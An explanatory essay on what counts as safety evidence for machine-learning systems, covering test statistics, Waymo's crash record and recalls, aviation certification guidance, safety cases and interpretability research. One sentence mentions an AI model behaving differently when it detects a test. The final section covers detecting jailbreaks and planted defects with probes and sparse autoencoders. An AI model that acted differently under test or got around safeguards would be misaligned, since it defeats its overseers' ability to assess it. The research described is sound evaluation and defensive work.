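People can test a system without the definition of a pedestrian that a proof would need, as long as they can tell when the system has failed. Anyone can see that a car has hit a person or driven into a closed lane. With enough trials in the conditions the system will meet in use, testers can use the number of failures to set a plausible upper limit on its failure rate, whatever the network is computing. This is why an unreadable implementation rules out so few of the testing methods in the car standard, though the number of trials needed makes testing difficult.

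### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. If p were as high as 3/n, that chance would be e⁻³, or about 5%. An engineer who has seen n trials and no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that

p < 3/n.

For example, 300 emergency stops without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below 1%.

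The same rule gives much larger numbers for rare events. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the US rate of fatal crashes has stayed at around 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. With a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the bottom of that range, a driverless fleet must drive about 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death before its operator can show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

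A common aviation target for failures that could destroy an airliner is no more than one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. Engineers usually reach such targets by combining redundant parts. Two sensors that each fail once in 30,000 hours would both fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours, if their failures were independent. Independence is a risky assumption for two networks trained on similar images, because both may well miss the same pedestrian.

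The rule of three also assumes that test conditions match use. A million miles of driving in dry weather provide very little evidence about driving in snow. The assumption also fails if an AI model detects a test and behaves differently during it.

The system must also stay the same. Strictly speaking, trials run before an update are evidence only about the earlier version, so the count starts again from zero. Engineers can sometimes argue that a small edit to ordinary code couldn't have affected anything else, but this is much harder to argue for a retrained network, because every weight may have changed.

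The need for independent trials is easy to overlook. SMIRK's camera takes ten frames a second, but ten frames of the same pedestrian are closer to one trial than to ten. Cars running the same software have a similar problem, since a situation that makes one car fail will probably make the next car that encounters it fail too.

### Searching for failures

Developers need to find bugs before a system has driven 275 million miles, so they also search for failures deliberately. Dong and colleagues call this debug testing and distinguish it from assessment testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in use. A deliberate search might find 50 failures that are common in use or 50 that no customer will ever encounter, so developers can't use the count as a failure rate in a safety case.

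Coverage is one way to guide the search. Programmers have long measured how much of a program their tests run, because tests can't reveal a bug in a line they never run. Neuron coverage applies this idea to networks by measuring the share of units that at least one test input activates. The analogy is weak, because a modest set of ordinary photographs can activate nearly every unit without including any dangerous scenes.

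High neuron coverage is poor evidence that few faults remain. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020) generated test inputs that raised coverage, and found that the sets with higher coverage exposed fewer defects and contained less natural-looking images. Some later criteria account for which inputs are likely in practice, but they are still designed to find failures, not to estimate how often they occur.

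Scenario tests start from situations that engineers already know to be dangerous. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. Waymo reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second figure is more informative, because replacing a drunk or speeding driver with software that obeys the speed limit would by itself prevent many such crashes. Neither figure is a crash rate, since the test began with crashes that had already happened and left out any new kind that the software might cause.

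Testers can use simulated traffic to estimate a crash rate. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator in which other road users behave as they do in ordinary traffic instead of following a script. In about 6,000 episodes, the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed 4.16 times per thousand miles, or about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. Measuring this on real roads would have been expensive and dangerous.

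But the simulator gave the planner the true positions of surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights. The result therefore leaves out every crash caused by the car failing to detect something, and perception is the hardest part of a learned system to specify. A simulator that also generated camera images could include those crashes, if the images were realistic enough.

### Weighting tests by use

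To turn test results into an estimate of reliability, engineers need an operational profile, which describes how often the system will meet each kind of input. They multiply the failure rate for each kind by its share of use and add up the results. Here is an example with invented figures for a pedestrian detector in two cities:

| Weather | Failure rate in tests | Share of use, first city | Share of use, second city |
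|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.1% | 90% | 70% |
| Rain | 1% | 9% | 20% |
| Snow | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Overall failure rate | | 0.28% | 1.27% |

The unchanged detector fails more than four times as often in the second city. Testers needn't copy the profile exactly, because they can run most of their tests in snow, where failures are common and the estimate matters most, and then weight the results to match the profile.

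This kind of testing is established practice for conventional software. For machine learning, Dong and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that used an operational profile, and neither covered robustness to small changes in the input. Their own method divides the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell, they estimate how often the network misclassifies inputs and how likely the system is to receive such inputs in use. Formal verification of local robustness checks whether any input near a given one can cause an error, but Dong and colleagues estimate the proportion that do, because every practical application tolerates some risk and hardly any network is perfect.

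A reliability estimate also needs a measure of its uncertainty. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023) studied a neural network that processes camera images for taxiing aircraft, similar to the network described earlier. To estimate the full probability distribution of its error, not just the average, they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows where data are sparse. Engineers can then distinguish conditions where the network is accurate from conditions where it has had little testing.

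All these methods depend on an accurate profile. An accurate profile is easiest to get for a system already in use, because its operator can count the situations that arise.

### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars have now driven far enough to show what operating records can establish about safety. Waymo compared its cars' record with that of human drivers. The Waymo record covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to June 2026.

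| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

For its own cars, Waymo uses the crash reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo counts every crash in which someone inside or outside the car was allegedly hurt, regardless of fault.

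The human figures start from police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

Chance explains very little of the gap. The rates work out to about 182 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with 1,023 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Random variation in Waymo's count would shift the 82% reduction only to between 79% and 85%. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%.

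Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes depends on the human benchmark. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so Waymo's reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. The benchmark also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo uses a sober and attentive reference driver in some simulations, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

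At the benchmark rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would average about three deaths over this distance and have a 5% chance of none. Even a record with no deaths would therefore be only just convincing as evidence that the fleet was safer than the benchmark. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to make a statistical judgement about fatalities.

### What outside researchers found

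The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. It took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles.

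The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's, although IIHS used a different method and an earlier period. But Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. The calculation is based on only 64 driverless crashes.

IIHS had to use mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily, so its study checks Waymo's analysis more than Waymo's data. Waymo's website also quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". Insurance claims are a useful second source because claimants have a strong reason to report a crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily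 injury than for the overall driving population. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The insurer Swiss Re led that study in collaboration with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent either.

A more specific objection is that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury when they crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined federal crash reports from all operators and found that 52% of the driverless cars in them were unoccupied. Among crashes of comparable severity, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. With occupied cars only, the driverless figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. These figures measure how often a crash injures someone, not how often cars crash. Waymo points out that airbags deploy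 whether or not anyone is inside, and its reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%. Empty cars probably make the injury figures look somewhat better than they should, but can't explain most of the difference.

Jang also found reason to be cautious about relying on written accounts of crashes. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. A language model given the operators' descriptions of the same crashes identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in only seven, despite instructions to rely on the geometry of the contact.

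Outsiders can't calculate crash rates for other companies, because operators have to report crashes but not miles driven. IIHS concluded that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. An operating record is useful as public evidence only if outsiders can see both the failures and the amount of use.

### Closed lanes and school buses

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, five of them on the same day. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo stopped its freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software. It resumed freeway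 driving on June 25, according to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

The problem came back, with eight incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Another car then tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that on November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide and issued a new recall, which Rivers puts at 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

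The comparison behind the 82% figure excludes freeways, so these failures don't contradict it, but they show how little a record from one environment can support a claim about another. TNW rightly objects that construction zones are common on American freeways, so testing could have anticipated the problem. The groups of five and seven cars on single days are also what one would expect if the trials weren't independent, since a software release can give many cars the same fault at once, which doesn't happen with human drivers.

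Other failures happened on ordinary streets, which the comparison does cover. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a recall that Waymo filed in December 2025 because its cars could stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo filed another recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), after an empty car encountered a flooded road that it couldn't cross. In November 2026, Waymo issued a recall over police hand signals after a car following an officer's directions had a collision when something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

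Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA has opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software update fixed the school-bus problem, since most of the violations happened after Waymo had installed it.

Passing a stopped school bus rarely injures anyone, so a fleet could do it many times without changing its injury rate. The same is true of driving into closed lanes; Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents. But either mistake could eventually kill a child or a road worker, so a safety case needs limits on specific dangerous actions as well as on crashes. These actions are also easier to measure than the deaths they might cause, because they happen far more often.

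The updates also complicate the crash record, because the 271.3 million miles combine many versions of Waymo's software and hardware. The rule of three applies only if the system stays the same. Waymo says that splitting the data by version would leave too few miles for firm conclusions. Combining the versions is a reasonable way to measure the effect of the whole programme, but it gives weaker evidence about the version that a passenger rides in today.

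### Explanations in Waymo's safety argument

An operating record can't justify a system's first release, because the system hasn't operated yet. Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether its software is safe enough, and uses crash data afterwards to check that the process works. Before a release, it breaks down the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria and evaluates the new version against them. The safety case describes the system, the methods and metrics for validating it, and the test results.

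This published account doesn't mention explanations of the model's decisions. Waymo's engineers may well use such explanations to find faults, but the public argument is based on how the cars behave in simulation and on the road.

Explanations might have helped with the construction-zone recalls. In its July filing with NHTSA, Waymo attributed the entries in May to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, didn't recognise the construction zone, or both. Fixing the first fault means changing the car's priorities, and fixing the second means improving its perception. The update addressed both, but the cars were entering closed lanes again by October. With a faithful explanation of what the software had computed in May, the engineers could have identified which fault they were dealing with. They would still have had to count later entries to find out whether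 the repair had worked.

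## What certification standards and safety cases accept as evidence

Waymo decides for itself what goes into its safety argument. An aircraft maker has to satisfy a regulator before any passengers board, so aviation's rules show more clearly what evidence outsiders accept. Europe's detailed guidance on learned systems calls for explanations, but mostly for purposes other than showing that a model is safe.

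### Two kinds of explainability in European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its current guidance on machine learning in March 2024, as the second issue of a concept paper. The guidance isn't a regulation, but applicants can use it to prepare for approval. EASA writes that any safety-related AI system should be explainable, meaning it can give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how it produces its results.

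EASA divides explainability by audience and covers the two kinds in separate chapters. Developers, certification authorities and accident investigators want details of how the model works inside. EASA covers these under AI assurance, alongside learning assurance, the controlled process of data management, training and verification that justifies using a trained model. Pilots and air traffic controllers want explanations they can use while they work, which EASA covers under human factors, along with teamwork, interface design and error management.

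The table lists the main objectives. The right-hand column follows EASA's suggestions where there are any, and otherwise the plain meaning of each objective.

| Objective | Evidence that would meet it |
|---|---|
| **Under AI assurance** | |
| EXP-02: "characterise the need for explainability" | A statement of what each group needs, covering at least the link between input and output, remaining bias and unintended behaviour |
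| EXP-03: "identify and document the methods" | A record of the methods chosen, such as saliency maps or the inputs that most strongly activate part of a network |
| EXP-04 to EXP-07: confidence and monitoring | A measured confidence level for outputs, and working monitors for inputs, outputs and confidence |
| EXP-08 and EXP-09: recording | Data from which an investigator can reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs before an accident |
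| **Under human factors** | |
| EXP-11: explanations "in a clear and unambiguous form" | Trials in which users perceive and understand the explanations |
| EXP-12: relevant explanations | Trials in which users can judge whether the system's decision is appropriate |
| EXP-13 to EXP-16: detail and timing | Reasons for how much the system explains and when, and a way for users to request more |
| EXP-17: "ensure the validity of the specified explanation" | EASA suggests none |
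| EXP-18 and EXP-19: unsafe conditions | Procedures, training and timely warnings |

Six of the nine objectives under AI assurance, EXP-04 to EXP-09, concern confidence, monitoring and recording. An engineer could meet all six without producing a saliency map. EXP-03 is the closest to XAI research, but as worded it only requires an applicant to choose methods that suit the stated needs and document them. It would not rule out Guided BackProp, whose maps stayed the same when researchers randomised the network. EASA calls its examples illustrative and expects better techniques to emerge.

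EXP-17 has a more serious gap. EASA lists five attributes of a good explanation for users: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. It suggests ways to demonstrate the first four but none for validity, which is the closest to faithfulness. Applicants therefore have to show that explanations are valid without an agreed method.

EXP-12 comes close to what a safety case would need, because a user who can judge whether a decision is appropriate can also reject a wrong one. But EASA only suggests what an explanation might contain, such as the system's goals, the context it considered and the weight of each factor. It doesn't suggest an experiment in which pilots receive wrong advice. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw each factor's weight were worse at catching the model's mistake.

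EASA also suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detail. That is probably true, but it is a poor guide to design if trusting users need the most help. Doctors with high trust in an AI accepted more of its wrong diagnoses, and counter-arguments helped them.

EASA says that learning assurance must first establish confidence in the model's performance and intended behaviour, and that "without this confidence, AI explainability is impractical". Many people had hoped for the reverse, that explanations would supply the confidence. EASA does say that explanation methods will support learning assurance, but it calls only learning assurance a prerequisite.

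*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* summarises the objectives of learning assurance as quantifiable bounds on how well the model generalises, verification against a formal specification, and evidence of stable behaviour across the whole operating domain, including rare cases. Applicants therefore need both proofs and tests. EASA also allows for networks that remain too opaque to meet every objective, but the applicant must then reduce the remaining risk in some other way.

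EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have, and whether users need new explanations depends on the class. Systems that only improve a pilot's information don't need them, because existing rules for displays are enough. EASA does expect them from systems that advise a pilot or share tasks with one. It sees no need for them in fully autonomous flight, because there is no end user. Explainability for developers and investigators applies at every level, as does learning assurance.

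### The 2025 proposal and what followed

In November 2025 EASA published its first draft rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The agency wants systems that are "both technically reliable and operationally understandable" (quoted in Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*).

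EASA kept explainability when it moved from guidance to draft rules. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA lists it as an element of the framework, along with technical robustness, risk mitigation and human oversight. Its stated purpose is to help operators understand a system's limits and intervene safely. EASA also told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical a learned system may be and doesn't permit learning during operation. Waller's slides in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* show over-reliance moving from the ethics objectives to human factors, which makes sense because the hazard arises between a person and a machine.

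The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety systems, air traffic control or maintenance if nobody can understand or track how they reach decisions. It wants them to meet the same standard as other aircraft systems. The request is consistent, but if regulators applied it literally, they would exclude nearly every neural network, including those that outperform the systems they replace.

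The draft rules are still some way from being law. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA had also not yet issued a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with no human user present. Comments on that issue closed in August.

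In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) now distinguishes AI assurance from transparency and explainability. It describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably, and transparency and explainability as information that people need to understand the system's function, limits and outputs. The paper also suggests questions for authorities to put to applicants. Those on AI assurance cover how the applicant selected and labelled the data, and how it verified that the model performs well, generalises and is robust. Explanations appear under the human role, in the same question as alerts, override and training. EASA warns against treating its themes as separate checklists. This is fair, since a pilot's ability to override a system can be part of what makes it safe, and that ability then needs its own evidence.

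### The industry standard

Applicants also need a standard that spells out how to meet the rules. Since 2019, two standards bodies have worked together on one, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) expects EASA to recognise the standard, so that following it would count as complying with the coming rules.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), starts from the problem that nobody can read a learned model or trace it to requirements. The committee proposes drawing a boundary around the learned part, setting requirements for its performance and data, and controlling its development. The presentation describes safety in ML as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

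That definition is too narrow for a whole aircraft, where the consequences of an error depend on everything around the network. The committee leaves those consequences to existing aircraft system standards, which still require a hazard assessment for each function.

The first issue has tight limits:

- It covers only supervised models that developers train offline and then leave fixed.
- It stops at level C for airborne software. Aviation grades software by the worst effect of its failure, and levels A and B cover failures that could destroy an aircraft or cause serious or fatal injuries.
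- Human factors and information security are out of scope.

For air traffic systems, the draft allows software up to level 2, whereas EASA's 2024 guidance would initially exclude both level 1 and level 2. For aircraft, EASA and the committee both accept nothing more critical than level C, so neither explanations nor the other kinds of evidence are opening the way to more critical uses of AI.

Because the first issue leaves out human factors, it also leaves out explanations for pilots. An applicant could follow it in full without showing that anyone understands the system's advice. The committee has a separate group on human factors, so this is more a division of labour than a rejection. EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page for the European committee lists that group's report as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

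The standard itself has the same status and due date. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish it in June 2026. It still had about 1,800 comments from the first US ballot to work through and planned a second ballot for March. Until the standard is published, aviation has no finished consensus standard for certifying a learned system, whether or not the system provides explanations.

The FAA takes a similarly gradual approach in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. It also intends to build on industry standards such as this one.

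### Cars and medical devices

Other industries have also begun to adapt their standards. An overview from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, lists ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, and ISO/IEC 5469, a more general document on functional safety and AI. ISO/IEC 5469 treats the degree of transparency and explainability as one of several properties that affect risk, including the level of automation and the complexity of the environment. On this view, opacity is a reason to look for more evidence, and explanation is one way to reduce opacity.

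Medical regulators put more weight on the user. In 2024 the US, Canadian and British regulators published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development and performance and, where it is available, its logic. It is sensible to expect the logic only where it is available, because a hospital can make good use of a device's error rates for patients over 80 even if nobody can explain its individual diagnoses. In the pneumonia experiment, such error rates would have been a much clearer warning than the heat maps.

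### The 34 documents in SMIRK's safety case

Standards define what kinds of evidence are admissible, but a complete safety case shows which evidence engineers choose when they have to persuade someone. SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, is a useful example because Borg and colleagues published the entire safety argument along with the software. They followed AMLAS, a six-stage method by Hawkins and colleagues that specifies the documents for each stage.

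| Stage | Documents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 7 | Descriptions of the system and its road environment, and the safety requirements that fall to the learned component |
| Requirements | 4 | Measurable requirements for the component, and the results of reviewing them |
| Data | 9 | A data specification with reasons for it, three separate sets of images, a log of how the team generated them, and validation results |
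| Learning | 5 | The trained model, a development log and the developers' own test results |
| Verification | 4 | Results on images kept away from the developers, and a log of the process |
| Deployment | 5 | Driving scenarios, tests of the complete system and a log of erroneous behaviour |

Each stage also includes an argument and the reusable template it is based on, so 12 of the 34 documents contain reasoning about evidence. None of the documents explains why a network produced a particular output, and neither of SMIRK's two networks generates explanations.

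People can review this safety case's requirements, data specification and arguments, which are in ordinary language. Nobody could review the weights, so AMLAS compensates with more scrutiny of what goes into the network and what comes out. The data stage unsurprisingly has the most documents, since the data define much of what the network should do, as a specification does for ordinary code.

The team could have used explanations without changing the method. If the brake reacted to a traffic cone, a saliency map might suggest which part of the cone looked like a person, and the team could note this in the log of erroneous behaviour before testing more cones.

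SMIRK is a single case in a simulator, with a driver who has no time to consult anything. It shows that engineers can build a full safety argument without explanations. The safety of a system that advises a doctor would also depend on the doctor's judgement, and its safety case would have to include the basis for that judgement.

### The argument for including explanations

Ward and Habli set out a way to do this in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems* (2020), which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* cites. Their pattern is a reusable argument that a model is interpretable enough for its role. The developer has to show that the right method produces the explanation, in the right format and context (the time, setting and audience).

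The pattern is useful because it breaks "the system is explainable" into smaller claims that a reviewer can challenge. For the biased pneumonia model's heat maps, the method is a map of image regions, the audience is hospital doctors, and the time is the moment of diagnosis. A developer would need evidence that such maps help those doctors reject biased predictions during diagnosis. The hospital experiment found no clear benefit of this kind, so a reviewer would have good grounds to refuse the claim. A developer with a better explanation and a better result could use the same pattern to support the claim.

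The most developed case for using explanations as safety evidence is *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022), which examines a model that advises when to take patients off mechanical ventilation. There is no clear specification for that decision, just as there is none for identifying a pedestrian. But clinicians know a lot about which signs matter, and explanations let them compare the model's reliance on those signs with what they know. The researchers used the results alongside other evidence in a safety argument, and concluded that explanation methods are valuable for assurance but not sufficient to assure safety.

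This position is stronger than the one most critics attack. Experts study the model before release, when they have time to follow up anything odd, so a busy doctor doesn't have to catch errors one at a time. The experts can also use knowledge that a test set may lack. If the model relied heavily on which ward a patient was in, a clinician would notice this even if the test data all came from the same hospital.

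The weak point is showing that the explanation is correct. In 2021, a certification working group of DEEL, a research project on dependable and explainable learning, noted in a white paper on machine learning in certified systems that methods for showing an explanation is correct were lacking. EASA cites the white paper on who needs explanations, but three years later its own guidance still offered nothing under EXP-17. Tests with planted cues can reveal some wrong explanations but cannot show that the rest are correct.

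Even a correct explanation may mislead clinicians who compare it with medical knowledge. In the earlier blood-pressure example, they might reject the good model because it uses age, or approve a worse one that ignores age and looks more sensible.

*Explainable AI* (2026) makes a broader claim for engineering models, comparing explanation to structural inspection. A bridge inspector looks for cracks as well as checking that the bridge has stood so far, and an explanation might likewise show whether a model relies on physically meaningful features. The paper proposes checking explanations against conservation laws and other established relations. This is more promising for a model of airflow than for one that detects pedestrians in photographs, where physics offers no comparable independent standard. But inspectors know from experience how cracks relate to collapse, and nobody has comparable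 records linking odd explanations to later failures.

### Looking inside a landing system

Some engineers now want to offer regulators evidence from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, instead of explanations for users. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) presents an example built around EASA's guidance. A network finds four points on a runway in an image from an approaching aircraft, and other software calculates the aircraft's position from them. The runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres.

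The researchers don't try to explain the whole network, which they consider out of reach. They test a condition that any acceptable network should meet, namely that it relies mostly on the runway's structure and very little on incidental style, such as haze or colour. The test has several steps:

1. The network divides the image into 256 patches and describes each patch z by 384 numbers.
2. An algorithm finds 512 recurring patterns, called atoms, such that a few of them approximately reproduce any patch: z ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …, where each d is an atom and most of the x values are zero.
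3. The training images come from four sources, two simulators and two collections of satellite imagery. An atom counts as content if it behaves the same way across all four, and as style otherwise.
4. The network's final layer scores a patch by a weighted sum, w·z. The contribution of each atom is therefore x(w·d), and the researchers can calculate how much weight falls on content.

Almost all of it did. This is better evidence than a saliency map in one respect, because it covers the whole network and the last step is exact arithmetic, apart from whatever the atoms fail to reproduce. The third step is the doubtful one, because it would count a taxiway that runs beside the runway in all four sources as content, though a network that relied on the taxiway could fail at an airport without one. Also, none of the four sources is a camera on a real aircraft.

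Valentin and colleagues also built a monitor that rejects an estimate when the network hasn't found enough runway features in the image. The monitor uses only 34 of the 512 atoms. On an artificial dataset, it correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of suitable and unsuitable images 96% of the time.

A monitor of this quality would be less useful in service than it sounds. It might catch 90% of unsuitable images while wrongly flagging 10% of good ones. If ten images in 10,000 are unsuitable, it would catch nine and raise 999 false alarms. Engineers could reduce the false alarms by combining successive frames, and they could measure the result without knowing what any atom means. For a safety case, the monitor's measured performance would probably be stronger evidence than the interpretation behind it.

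EASA's guidance supports this work less directly than the researchers suggest. They read it as requiring monitoring of a network's internal features, and cite an objective that a system should build its own "situation representation". EASA lists that objective under human factors, in a section on AI that collaborates with a pilot, and uses the term for the system's picture of the aircraft, its surroundings and its user. A network that locates runway corners may not need such a picture. The work addresses a need for evidence that a model isn't using shortcuts, but EASA's guidance doesn't yet require evidence from inside the network in this form.

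### Legal duties to explain decisions

The law imposes some duties to explain that have little to do with certification. A person refused a bank loan may want to know why, to correct a mistake or challenge the decision. *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025), written by lawyers for a business journal, finds that the GDPR, a data-protection law, gives people in the EU and the UK a right to an explanation of automated or semi-automated decisions that significantly affect them.

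Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. When an organisation relies on certain high-risk AI systems for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, the person affected can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision if they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The EU has since amended the Act through the AI Omnibus. THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the date for new rules, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists a ban on "nudification" apps for the same month.

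These rights are meant to ensure fairness to individuals. The Commission's page says that when nobody can find out why an AI system made a decision, it is hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged, for instance in a job application. *Task 1*, guidance from the British data-protection regulator (ICO), accordingly has organisations consider the field, the particular use and the impact on the individual when they choose which explanations to prioritise. It adds that the other explanations will probably still be useful for an organisation's own accountability or audits.

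Such an explanation comes after the decision, concerns one person and can succeed even if the system is unreliable. If a bank's model wrongly counts a paid debt as unpaid, an accurate explanation lets the applicant get the error corrected. A pedestrian can't have an emergency brake's error corrected afterwards, so the brake has to work the first time.

Article 86 reflects the difference. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in one annex of the Act, including credit scoring and recruitment, but exempts AI used as a safety component in road traffic management or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Those systems must still meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight.

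## Experiments on finding defects from model internals

The AI Act requires explanations for the person a decision affects, while interpretability research on language models is usually for developers or auditors looking for defects. A saliency map relates a network's output to its input, whereas interpretability tools examine the activity inside the network as it turns input into output.

The data scientists who used older tools to look for planted defects missed more than half of them. To test whether reading a model's internals works better, researchers have again planted defects and counted how often someone finds them.

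### Probes, sparse autoencoders and translation into text

A language model breaks text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Nobody can read these lists directly, so researchers use several kinds of tools to interpret them.

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. The usual kind is linear and calculates

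score = w·a + b,

where a is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples. Given enough requests labelled harmful or harmless, a probe may learn to tell them apart from the model's activity alone. Probes are cheap, but someone has to know what to look for and supply the labels.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It splits the activations into candidate features, much as the runway researchers split image patches into atoms:

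a = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + e.

Each d is now a feature, and e is whatever the features fail to reproduce. Software then writes a short description of each feature, such as "criticism of government". An auditor can look through the active features for anything suspicious without deciding in advance what the defect might be.

The newest tools translate activations into text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and a natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of them. The Jacobian lens identifies the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version of the lens that discards noisy readings and more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

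An activation oracle answers in sentences, which are easier to read than saliency maps, but its answers are still post-hoc explanations from a second model. They can be fluent and wrong, so their faithfulness needs testing too.

### Sparse autoencoders and probes on a known problem

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help to detect harmful intent in users' requests. The test included jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. These differed from the jailbreaks in the training data, because a detector that recognises only familiar jailbreaks is of little use.

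Probes using sparse autoencoder features did worse on new jailbreaks than ordinary probes, which were nearly perfect. The team had reasonably expected the opposite, because an ordinary probe can use every number in the activations and so can learn accidental patterns in the training examples. A probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to do so.

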